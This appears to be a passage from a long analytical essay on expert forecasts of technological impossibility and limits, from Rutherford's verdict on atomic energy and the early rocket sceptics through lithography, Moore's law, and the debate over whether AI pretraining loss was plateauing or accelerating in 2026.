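- Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery of fission, quote a version with an explicit condition: "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

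Rutherford was right if his claim included that condition. In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his laboratory, split lithium atoms with accelerated protons. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in a hundred million caused one. At a million electronvolts per proton, the machine would have used about six million times as much energy as it released. If he made the claim without the condition, he was wrong. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, presents the remark as a general warning to people looking for power in atomic transmutations. The reports do not make clear which claim he made.

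Rutherford did not know about nuclear fission. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Each split releases about 200 million electronvolts and two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei, so nobody has to supply a particle for every reaction. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor on 2 December 1942, nine years after the speech. *Overconfident Pessimism* gives the gap as 18 years, which would fit 1951, when a reactor first generated electricity.

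In 1933, the Associated Press asked other scientists about Rutherford's verdict, and three agreed with it. H. H. Sheldon of New York University would not believe "that the end of discovery of new and fundamental principles" had come. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure of success but called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". Sheldon's reason for doubting Rutherford turned out to be right. Lawrence was hoping to improve a known process. Badash and colleagues say the same of all the optimists and conclude that nobody anticipated a new phenomenon like fission.

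Niels Bohr said in January 1936 that practical atomic energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. He had missed nuclear fission, although physicists in Rome had probably split uranium in 1934 and mistaken the fragments for new heavy elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that same year that a uranium nucleus might break into several large pieces, but nobody followed up on her suggestion. When Otto Frisch told Bohr about fission three years after his forecast, Bohr exclaimed that they had all been fools not to see it before.

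The physicist Leo Szilard objected that Rutherford could not know what somebody else might invent, as The New York Review of Books recounts. Szilard then refuted him by thinking of the nuclear chain reaction, though it is uncertain when. Popular accounts often say it was the morning after Rutherford spoke. Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, notes that Szilard himself gave two versions, one in which he had the idea as soon as he read the *Times* report and another in which he puzzled over the problem for weeks, until early October. Jardine thinks the second is more plausible but admits that she is guessing.

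Szilard's idea also needed an element that would release two neutrons after absorbing one, and he did not know of any. In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller remembered beryllium as the obvious choice, but it didn't work when Szilard tried it. Indium failed too. In the last days of 1938, Szilard asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction. A month later, after hearing about fission, he cabled to cancel the request. Even Szilard, the person most determined to prove Rutherford wrong, could not do it until somebody else discovered fission.

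According to *Advent calendar #23*, the historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford did not believe his own verdict and was hiding the prospect of a terrible weapon. This has some support, since around 1930 Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter for the country's defence. But in a public lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities for atomic energy, if somebody could find a way to produce them using little energy. It would be odd for him to publicize the most promising route if he were trying to hide the prospect of a weapon.

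Rutherford had also expressed doubts in private, writing to a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". The inference was reasonable, but uranium had in fact sustained chain reactions on Earth nearly two billion years ago. French scientists found the remains of these natural reactors at Oklo in Gabon in 1972.

### Fermi's ten per cent

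Early in 1939, Szilard wanted physicists to keep their fission research secret from Nazi Germany. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that when he and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that they might die of it.

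Fermi lacked a measurement of how many neutrons each fission released, and everyone in the conversation knew that this was what to measure. He reconsidered secrecy in March, after the first evidence came in. By April, teams in New York and Paris had found that each fission released between two and three and a half neutrons on average.

A single forecast of 10% cannot show that Fermi was overconfident, but Robert Oppenheimer made a clearer error at about the same time. Badash and colleagues report that when Luis Alvarez told him about fission, Oppenheimer "proved" that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the pulses from splitting nuclei on an oscilloscope, changed his mind within minutes and was soon talking about bombs. Frisch had concluded that a chain reaction could not happen, because if it could, uranium deposits would no longer exist. His reasoning was close to Rutherford's argument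 about the ancient planet.

### Newcomb, Pickering and Wilbur Wright on flight

Clarke treats Newcomb's verdict on flying machines as a failure of nerve, because George Cayley, John Stringfellow and Octave Chanute had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. But Clarke also says that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics. That is a better explanation, since someone who doesn't know a field can miss its published results without being afraid of them. Clarke adds, without giving a source, that after the Wrights succeeded, Newcomb conceded that flying machines might be marginally possible but denied that one could carry a passenger as well as a pilot. The Wrights carried a passenger in May 1908.

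A few years after the first flights, another astronomer, William Pickering, argued from the cube law, by which the power needed to overcome air resistance grows as the cube of speed. If 30 horsepower gave 40 miles per hour, then 100 miles per hour would require

30 × (100/40)³ ≈ 470 horsepower

and he saw no hope, with the devices then available, of aeroplanes racing against trains or cars. The arithmetic is correct for a single machine. In 1912, however, Jules Védrines flew faster than 100 miles per hour with an engine of about 140 horsepower, because his monoplane had much less drag for its size. Newcomb had made the same mistake with his law of scale.

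Wilbur Wright knew the field well when he said in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, a forecast he recounted in a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France. If he remembered correctly, he made it in a year when the brothers' glider had produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of model wings themselves. They needed better data, a better propeller and more practice at control. Wilbur had underestimated how quickly steady work would provide these, which took a little over two years.

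### Lindemann, Bush and the long-range rocket

Frederick Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell, was Winston Churchill's scientific adviser. According to Clarke, Lindemann told the British government that the V-2, the German ballistic missile, was only a propaganda rumour. He was arguing against the rocket in 1943, but German engineers had already flown it successfully in October 1942.

In May 1945, with the V-2 no longer in doubt, Lindemann explained to the House of Lords why a much longer-range rocket would be useless. His reasoning follows from the rocket equation

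*v* = *u* ln(*M*/*m*)

where *v* is the rocket's final speed, *u* the speed of its exhaust, *M* its mass at launch and *m* its mass after burning its fuel. A range of 3,000 miles requires about 6 kilometres per second, and the V-2's exhaust left at about 2.1. *M*/*m* is then about 17, which means that fuel makes up 94% of the rocket. The other 6% has to include the tanks, the engine and the warhead. Lindemann correctly said that the fuel would exceed 90%, and left his listeners to conclude that nobody would bother to build such a thing.

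One way round this is to build the rocket in stages and drop each stage when it is empty. If two stages each add 3 kilometres per second, each needs to be only about 76% fuel, counting everything it carries. Rocket enthusiasts had known this for years. P. E. Cleator's *Rockets Through Space* described plans for multi-stage rockets. In March 1936 the astronomer Richard Woolley reviewed the book in *Nature* and dismissed Cleator's proposals as "essentially impracticable".

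A small payload can also be worth carrying if it is destructive enough. Clarke thinks Lindemann's conclusion was true in the spring of 1945 but false by the summer, when the atomic bomb existed. The bomb weighed about five tons, so an intercontinental rocket carrying it would have to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the V-2. Lindemann knew about the secret bomb project and could not have mentioned it in public, but the idea of an atomic bomb was not secret. According to *The next next war* (2007), the Earl of Darnley told the Lords in a 1945 debate that an atomic bomb the size of a man's hand could have destroyed a city as large as London.

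Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, testified to a Senate committee on 3 December 1945, when the atomic bomb was already public knowledge. Clarke quotes him as saying that nobody in the world knew how to land an atomic weapon on a city 3,000 miles away, and predicting that nobody would do it for "a very long period of time". The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957. The missile had required better guidance, much larger engines and a way to protect the warhead from heat during re-entry, but no new law of physics.

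Clarke blames the American military's neglect of long-range rockets on the greatest failure of nerve in history. That seems a harsh judgement of Bush's forecast. He was right that nobody yet knew how to build such missiles, and the twelve years it took may or may not count as "a very long period". His conclusion that Americans could leave them "out of our thinking" was much less defensible.

Two of Clarke's other examples are less ambiguous. In 1926, A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine contains fewer than 1,500, and concluded that shooting at the Moon was "basically impossible". The figures are right, but only the payload has to escape, not the fuel. In 1941, the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at launch to take one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke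 puts the true figure at about one ton. Campbell had assumed a wasteful route and such slow acceleration that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground. Robert Goddard had published a better analysis two decades earlier.

### Undiscovered principles and overlooked ones

| Verdict | What was missing | Who had it at the time | How long the verdict lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
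| **Undiscovered principle** | | | |
| Comte, 1835: nobody can learn the chemistry of the stars | The law linking elements to spectral lines | Nobody | 24 years |
| Rutherford, 1933: no useful power from splitting atoms | Fission that releases spare neutrons | Nobody | 9 years |
| **Missing measurement** | | | |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: no flight for 50 years | Accurate figures for lift | Nobody, but he knew how to get them | 2 years |
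| Fermi, 1939: a 10% chance of a chain reaction | The number of neutrons per fission | Nobody, but he knew how to get it | Weeks for the neutrons, under 4 years for the reactor |
| **Known principle overlooked or misapplied** | | | |
| Newcomb, 1903: no practicable flying machine by known means | Aerodynamics and control | The Wrights | 2 months |
| Bickerton, 1926: no shot can reach the Moon | The fuel can stay behind | Rocket pioneers | 33 years |
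| Campbell, 1941: a Moon rocket needs a million tons per pound | An efficient route and faster acceleration | Rocket pioneers | 28 years |
| Lindemann, 1943: the V-2 is a rumour | A large liquid-fuelled engine | German engineers | Already false |
| Lindemann, 1945: long-range rockets are impracticable | Staging, and a warhead worth carrying | Rocket pioneers and bomb scientists | 12 years |
| Bush, 1945: no intercontinental missile for a very long time | Years of engineering along known lines | Nobody had done the work | Under 12 years |

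Only Comte and Rutherford lacked a principle that nobody had discovered. This agrees with Clarke's impression that failures of nerve are more common, but the pattern is largely a result of which examples Clarke chose. He had campaigned for space flight when eminent scientists ridiculed it, and he admits to enjoying the chance to say "I told you so". Someone who had spent those years in medicine would have collected different mistakes, perhaps in different proportions.

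The table also suggests that different mistakes need different remedies. Newcomb, Bickerton and Campbell could have corrected theirs by asking the right people or reading the right book. But nobody could have told Rutherford about fission in 1933. At most, he could have stated the condition "with our present knowledge" clearly enough for every reporter to print it.

### The dispute over what the cases prove

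The philosopher Toby Ord uses several of these cases in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He concludes that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we have reason to be sceptical of it, but not "to bet our lives against it". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already used the same cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argues that people outside a project may see no clear sign that a technology is close until it exists. He suggests that while the first reactor was running in Chicago, anyone outside Fermi's circle probably still felt that atomic energy was fifty years away.

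Michael Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), largely agrees with their conclusions but finds the cases weaker than they look. Rutherford's dismissal provoked Szilard, so it is less surprising that the chain reaction followed soon after, and Rutherford may have been hiding what he thought. Fermi's 10% may have been well calibrated. Wright may have invented his 1901 remark, misremembered it or said it in frustration, and he did not publish it as a forecast. Yudkowsky also links to a list of famous people who called flight impossible, but Aird searched for the first and last quotations on it and could substantiate only the first.

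Aird also doubts that nuclear weapons are a good guide to how visible other technologies will be, because governments developed them in wartime secrecy. Badash and colleagues give stronger evidence about how visible the bomb was. They report that newspapers discussed uranium bombs throughout 1939, and conclude that any literate person could have known such weapons were conceivable. But most nuclear physicists thought that if anybody built one, it would be the next generation. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds much better for the bomb's date than for its possibility, since people had very little warning that it was six years away.

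Several readers defended Ord and Yudkowsky. One argued that Rutherford's effect on Szilard strengthens their case, because Rutherford's failure to foresee that his own denial would prompt the discovery is a good example of how unpredictable technology is. Aird partly accepted this. The reader who made this argument added that if such denials regularly backfired, the greatest dangers would come from the technologies experts had most firmly dismissed. No one in the discussion offered evidence that such denials regularly backfire.

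The argument about Fermi was mostly about communication. Another reader pointed out that if experts say "remote" when they privately mean 10%, the public cannot tell whether a technology is close. Aird replied that somebody can ask for a number, as Rabi did. The reader also argued that the exact figure hardly matters, because Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible when he was less than four years from running a reactor, which shows how much he did not know. This is good evidence that the question was hard, but not that Fermi was overconfident, because an estimate of 10% leaves someone who knows little reasonable room for being wrong.

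A third objection was that critics can excuse almost any failed prediction of the last century. This is fair, and it applies equally to people who collect failures and overlook the ambiguities. The remedy is to decide which statements count as forecasts before checking how they turned out.

Aird noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell drew on the same few stories, and wondered whether clear failures by relevant experts might be hard to find. Clarke's collection makes that less likely. Campbell's calculation appeared in the *Philosophical Magazine* in January 1941 and Woolley's review in *Nature* in March 1936, so both can be read in context. They show that clear failures exist, but not how common they are.

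### Verdicts that held and a promise that slipped

In 1775, the French Academy of Sciences resolved to stop examining proposals for perpetual-motion machines and for squaring the circle. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, so the academicians could not have cited it. They relied on mechanics and a long history of failed attempts. In 1882, mathematicians proved that the circle cannot be squared with ruler and compass. In both cases, the principle still undiscovered in 1775 supported the sceptics.

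The sceptics also appear to have been right about cold fusion. In March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a jar of heavy water. Physicists objected that fusion on the claimed scale should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone nearby, and most laboratories that repeated the experiment found nothing. In 2019, researchers funded by Google reported that several years of careful attempts had produced no evidence of cold fusion. An undiscovered process might have made it possible, as fission did for atomic energy, but none has been found.

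These verdicts count against Clarke's Law, that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, "he is very probably wrong". The law would have favoured Fleischmann and Pons in 1989, and Clarke himself took cold fusion seriously in the 1990s.

Distinguished scientists can also be too optimistic. In August 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In January 1958, Cockcroft, who had split the lithium atom with Walton, said he was 90% certain that neutrons from a British machine called ZETA came from the kind of fusion its designers wanted. Within months, his colleagues found that they did not. In December 2022, a laboratory experiment released more energy from fusion than its lasers had delivered to the fuel for the first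 time, but the lasers had drawn roughly a hundred times as much energy from the electricity grid as the fusion released.

Physicists already understood the basic principle of fusion when Bhabha spoke. Rutherford and two colleagues had fused heavy hydrogen in the laboratory in 1934, more than four years before anyone recognised fission. Fission nevertheless went from discovery to a working reactor in four years, while controlled fusion took several decades to reach that energy milestone. A forecaster who knows whether a technology still lacks a principle therefore learns less about when it will arrive than one might expect. Bhabha did not foresee how hard it would be to confine hot plasma, and Rutherford missed a route that nobody knew existed.

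### Why quotations cannot give an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires counting all the verdicts, including the correct ones. People rarely collect correct verdicts of impossibility, because there is little to tell when an engineer says a proposed machine won't work and it doesn't. Yudkowsky once wrote that flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible whether they were a century or five years away. A reader of *Overconfident Pessimism* objected that Yudkowsky had chosen his examples selectively, since five years before the first Moon landing people could see that it was only a few years off.

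Suppose experts have issued 10,000 verdicts of impossibility. If 1% were wrong, there are 100 failures to quote, and if half were wrong, there are 5,000. A writer who wants four examples will find them in either case, so finding four hardly helps to show which error rate is right. Aird makes the same point with error rates of 1% and 99%. Four wrong verdicts would be much stronger evidence of a high error rate if they were the only four drawn, and drawn at random. The chance of that result is 1 in 16 if half of all verdicts are wrong, and 1 in 100 million if only 1% are.

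One of Aird's readers answered that even a very small sample can be informative, and gave the example of weighing a single sweet from a packet when you have no idea what they weigh. Aird agreed but said the main problem is how people choose the sample. Weighing one sweet works because you take it from the packet without looking for an unusually heavy one.

Errors are also difficult to count. Rutherford and the three scientists who agreed with him in 1933 were all missing the same discovery, yet a collection of quotations could easily list them as four errors. Some quotations may not be forecasts. Another reader of *Overconfident Pessimism* suggested that a dismissive remark about computers in 1943 might have fairly described demand for the computers that existed then.

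Another of Aird's readers proposed a way to get a number from chosen examples. If aircraft and nuclear weapons are both among the hundred most important technologies, then at least 2% of those technologies took almost the whole world by surprise. This estimate has a denominator, and it is a reasonable minimum if one accepts the list and the description of the two cases. But the list includes only technologies that worked and leaves out the machines that experts correctly called impossible. It can suggest how often important inventions surprise people, but it cannot show how often a verdict of impossibility is wrong.

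## Predicted limits to technologies already in use

Unlike Newcomb and Rutherford, experts who predict the limits of a working technology can measure the device and usually have a formula for its performance. Many have still set the limit too low, often by combining a sound formula with assumptions about lenses, materials or methods that later changed.

### Abbe's limit on the microscope

In 1873, the physicist Ernst Abbe worked out how fine a detail a light microscope can show. Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, so even a single glowing point appears as a blurred spot. Two points merge if they are closer together than about

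*d* = λ/(2NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light of 550 nanometres and an excellent lens with an NA of 1.4, *d* is 550/2.8, or about 196 nanometres. A microscope with that resolution can show a bacterium, but not the proteins inside it. According to the review *STED nanoscopy*, scientists widely believed until 1994 that optical microscopy had reached its limit.

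In that year, Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed stimulated emission depletion, or STED. One beam makes a spot of fluorescent molecules glow, and the spot is as blurred as Abbe's formula requires. A second beam, shaped like a doughnut, switches off the molecules around the edge, so that only those in the middle still glow. The resolution becomes roughly

*d* = λ/(2NA√(1 + *I*/*I*ₛ))

where *I* is the intensity of the doughnut beam and *I*ₛ is a constant that depends on the dye. If *I* is 99 times *I*ₛ, the microscope can show details ten times finer, about 20 nanometres across.

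Eric Betzig used another method in 2006. According to the Nobel Prize press release, scientists photograph the same area many times, let only a few scattered molecules glow each time, and superimpose the images. The glowing molecules are too far apart for their spots to overlap, and a computer can find the centre of each spot to within much less than the spot's width. If the blur has a standard deviation of 85 nanometres, the computer can use 400 photons to find the centre to within about 85/√400, or 4 nanometres.

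Abbe's limit still holds, as Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* points out. It applies to points that glow at the same time, but biologists had taken it as a limit on anything a light microscope could show. Hell got around it without a new principle by using stimulated emission, which Albert Einstein had described in 1917. Betzig's method depended more on discovery, because it used molecules that light can switch on, and W. E. Moerner's group had first reported such switching in single fluorescent proteins in 1997.

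### The long life of optical lithography

Chip makers print circuits by projecting a pattern through a lens onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer. Finer lines make faster and cheaper chips. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (working paper 1994, journal article 1995), the economist Rebecca Henderson traced what the industry's experts believed about the finest line that light could print. She interviewed more than a hundred people and collected data on every project to develop a new printing machine from 1962 to 1986.

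The experts used a close relative of Abbe's formula:

finest line = *k*₁λ/NA

where *k*₁ depends on the coating, the lens and how well the factory controls the process. In 1977 they took *k*₁ to be about 1 and thought that NA could not exceed 0.167. With the 436-nanometre light then in use, the limit was 0.436/0.167, or 2.6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). They expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light within about a decade. The predicted limit then fell each time an assumption changed.

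| Assumptions | Predicted limit, in micrometres |
|---|---|
| 436 nm light, NA of 0.167, *k*₁ = 1 | 2.6 |
| 240 nm light, same lens and *k*₁ | 1.44 |
| 436 nm light, larger lenses | 0.9 |
| 240 nm light, larger lenses | 0.5 |
| 240 nm light, larger lenses, *k*₁ = 0.5 | 0.2 |

Henderson calls the 240-nanometre source the "i-line", which looks like a slip because the i-line is at 365 nanometres. At that wavelength, the second limit would rise to 2.2 micrometres.

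The limit on the lens shows most clearly how an assumption came to look like physics. A larger lens prints finer lines but has a smaller depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp. Depth of focus is 0.5λ/NA², and manufacturers wanted it to be three times the width of the finest line. With *k*₁ = 1, that gives

0.5λ/NA² = 3λ/NA, so NA = 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167

The NA limit of 0.167 depended on the ratio of 3, which was only the margin of error that factories needed at the time. It looks like a constant of optics because the wavelength cancels out. Once factories had learned to manage with a ratio of 1, the same algebra gave a limit of 0.5. The experts had also assumed that the machines would keep using mirrors to focus light, and mirrors are hard to make with an NA above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon soon made unexpectedly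 large lenses. Meanwhile, better coatings and tighter control reduced *k*₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

When Henderson wrote, experts put the limit for lines printed with light at about 0.2 micrometres and implied that makers of the most advanced chips would stop using light within three or four years. Twenty years later, Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reported that manufacturers had extended the use of 193-nanometre light to what they called 14-nanometre chips. The name overstates how small the features were, but the lines on Intel's version repeated every 42 nanometres, compared with every 400 nanometres at the predicted limit.

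A firmer limit is that *k*₁ cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. With 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35, which requires water between the lens and the wafer, the finest line is about 36 nanometres wide. Manufacturers went further by building up one pattern in several steps, much as Betzig built up one image from many. They did all this through persistent engineering based on known principles, and the experts had underestimated how far that could go.

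IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. According to the industry site SemiWiki, the project rested mainly on the false assumption that light could not print features smaller than 0.25 micrometres. The experts were right, however, that manufacturers would eventually want much shorter wavelengths. In *Physics World*, McKenzie (2023) describes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, close to X-rays. Factories began mass production with them around 2019, about thirty years later than the early forecasts implied.

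Henderson studied this industry because its predicted limits kept failing, so her study cannot show how often such limits fail in general. The five limits in the table also come from one formula and overlapping assumptions, so they count as far fewer than five independent errors. But there is also a bias in the other direction, because a predicted limit can fulfil itself if companies stop investing in the old technology, as Henderson notes. If companies had abandoned optical lithography in 1980, historians might now describe 1.44 micrometres as its physical limit.

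### Forecasts of the end of Moore's law

In 1964, the engineer Harry Knowles predicted that within ten years people would put 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, was in the audience and thought the prediction "ridiculous", according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. A year later, Moore made a similarly bold forecast. He extended a short run of data and predicted that the number of components on the most complex chips would double every year, from about 60 in 1965 to about 64,000 in 1975. The most complex chip of 1975 had about 32,000, which was half his prediction but several hundred times the 1965 figure.

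In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) was less satisfied with his next forecast. In 1975 he had calculated that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years, because designers had used up the spare room on the chip. But he predicted that the slowdown would start five years later, because he knew that Intel was about to release much larger memories called charge-coupled devices. Engineers then discovered that alpha particles from a chip's own packaging could erase stored data. The new memories were especially vulnerable and never reached the market, and the slowdown began at once. Moore had been too optimistic because of a phenomenon not yet discovered, and his inside knowledge of Intel's plans had made his forecast worse.

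In the same 1995 paper, Moore wrote of lines finer than 0.18 micrometres, "I do not see any way that conventional optics carries us any further." He admitted that he and others had said this about one micrometre, but he thought the materials would force a change this time. Within about ten years, manufacturers were using lenses and ultraviolet light to make chips of the 90-nanometre generation. McKenzie reports that, twenty years after the paper, Moore told an interviewer he could never see more than a couple of generations ahead before some kind of wall, "but those walls keep receding."

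Chips did reach other limits. For decades, engineers had lowered a chip's voltage as they shrank its transistors, which kept the heat from each square millimetre roughly constant while the chip ran faster. By about 2004 they could not lower the voltage much further without the transistors leaking too much current. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor that year because it would have been too hard to cool. The industry's consensus roadmap had at first predicted 10 gigahertz for the 45-nanometre generation, but those chips ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Markov blames such optimism on forecasters who assumed solutions before anyone had developed them and overlooked important limits. The experts who drew up the roadmap therefore overestimated chip speeds in the same period when others were too pessimistic about how small transistors could get.

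Moore's warning about rising costs has also proved more accurate than his warning about optics. A typical piece of factory equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968, and in 1995 he expected a lithography machine to cost $12 million within a few years. He concluded that the pace of progress would increasingly depend on finance. McKenzie puts the price of an extreme-ultraviolet machine above $150 million and that of a leading factory at $33 billion, which only a handful of companies can consider spending.

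Whether Moore's law has ended depends on how the law is defined. The encyclopedia article *Moore's law* says that chip designers have reported progress slightly slower than the law predicts since about 2010. In September 2022, the head of the chip company Nvidia considered the law dead, and the head of Intel disagreed. Forecasters who predicted a gradual slowdown and rising costs did reasonably well, but most of those who named a smallest feature size did not.

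### Carnot, Shannon and limits that held

In 1824, the engineer Sadi Carnot argued that no engine driven by heat can exceed a certain efficiency, whatever its mechanism. In modern terms, the largest fraction of the heat that it can turn into work is

1 − *T*c/*T*h

where *T*h is the temperature of the heat source and *T*c that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes steam at 600 °C and gives off waste heat at 27 °C cannot exceed 1 − 300/873, or 66%. Real steam power stations reach less than 50%.

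Carnot reasoned that an engine more efficient than an ideal one could drive the ideal engine backwards, and that the pair would then be a perpetual-motion machine, producing work with no net flow of heat from hot to cold. He wrongly thought that heat was an indestructible fluid, but his limit on efficiency outlasted that theory. In 1850, after the discovery of the conservation of energy, the physicist Rudolf Clausius rebuilt the argument without the fluid by showing that such a pair would move heat from cold to hot with no outside work.

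The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a communication channel has a capacity, a maximum rate at which anyone can send data through it with as few errors as they like. For a channel with a bandwidth of *B* hertz and random noise, it is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

bits per second, where *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,100 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 31,000 bits per second. Engineers later got far more out of the same copper wires, but they did so by reducing the noise or using a wider band, both of which raise *C*. Nobody has exceeded the capacity itself. By contrast, many engineers treated a lower rate, the cutoff rate, as the practical ceiling because decoding seemed too laborious above it. Practical codes passed it in 1993.

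Carnot's and Shannon's limits apply to every device that meets a few stated conditions, including devices nobody has imagined. The lithographers' limit of 1.44 micrometres applied only to machines with a particular lens, light source and coating. A forecaster can tell the two kinds of limit apart by asking what would have to happen for the limit to be wrong. Exceeding Carnot's limit would require heat to flow unaided from cold to hot. Getting below 1.44 micrometres required a better lens.

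Even a law of nature applies only under its stated conditions. A fuel cell, for example, can exceed the efficiency of a heat engine because it turns chemical energy directly into electricity. The most secure limits also tend to be too loose to help with forecasts. Markov cites calculations from basic physics that would let Moore's law continue for 150 or even 600 years, when the industry consensus was 10 to 20. Experts forecasting the next decade usually have to rely on less secure limits.

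### Forecasts of a limit to AI scaling

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. They measure progress by the loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^−0.99, or 37%, for the correct token.

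In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and model size, as recounted on the podcast CoRecursive. The exponent for computing power was about 0.05, so ten times as much computing cuts the loss by 11% (10^−0.05 = 0.89), and halving it takes about a million times as much. Even if developers keep multiplying their computing power at a steady rate, each tenfold increase removes 11% of a smaller loss, so absolute progress should slow.

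Scarce data was another reason to expect a slowdown. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. In December of that year, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said at a conference that because there is only one internet, pretraining as people knew it would end.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on 22 November 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and said that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A figure of 0.76 corresponds to a typical probability of 47%.

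Two days later the AI evaluator METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the earlier rate and less than nine months at the later one.

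The forecast slowdown appeared for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 hardly improved on GPT-4 in pretraining, though GPT-4 was almost three years older. Anyone looking at these data at the end of 2025 could reasonably have thought that pretraining had reached its limit, and would have been proved wrong within months.

Even if pretraining had reached a limit, AI could still have improved by other means. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability. The change came with reasoning models, which developers train further to work through problems step by step. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. The three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers. Ivanov's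 *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated that among models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as it does at the frontier.

### What could explain the 2026 acceleration

The measurements may be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts that the acceleration is one. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and later models would look worse than they were. This could have hidden some progress between 2023 and 2025, but it would not explain a steep fall in 2026 unless something else changed then.

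The pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit. The steep line would reflect the company catching up, and the fall in loss should slow once it has done so. OpenAI has suggested the opposite, that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The losses of the next few models should help to show which view is right.

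Better data may also have contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. These experiments used far less computing power than a leading model and stopped before the 2026 acceleration, so they cannot directly explain it. But they show a weakness in forecasts based on the amount of text, which assume that a given amount will always teach a model the same amount.

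The acceleration also has yet to appear in two general indices of capability, although OpenAI's losses break with the earlier trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that this discrepancy arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, who is now at Anthropic and published that company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, cautions that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

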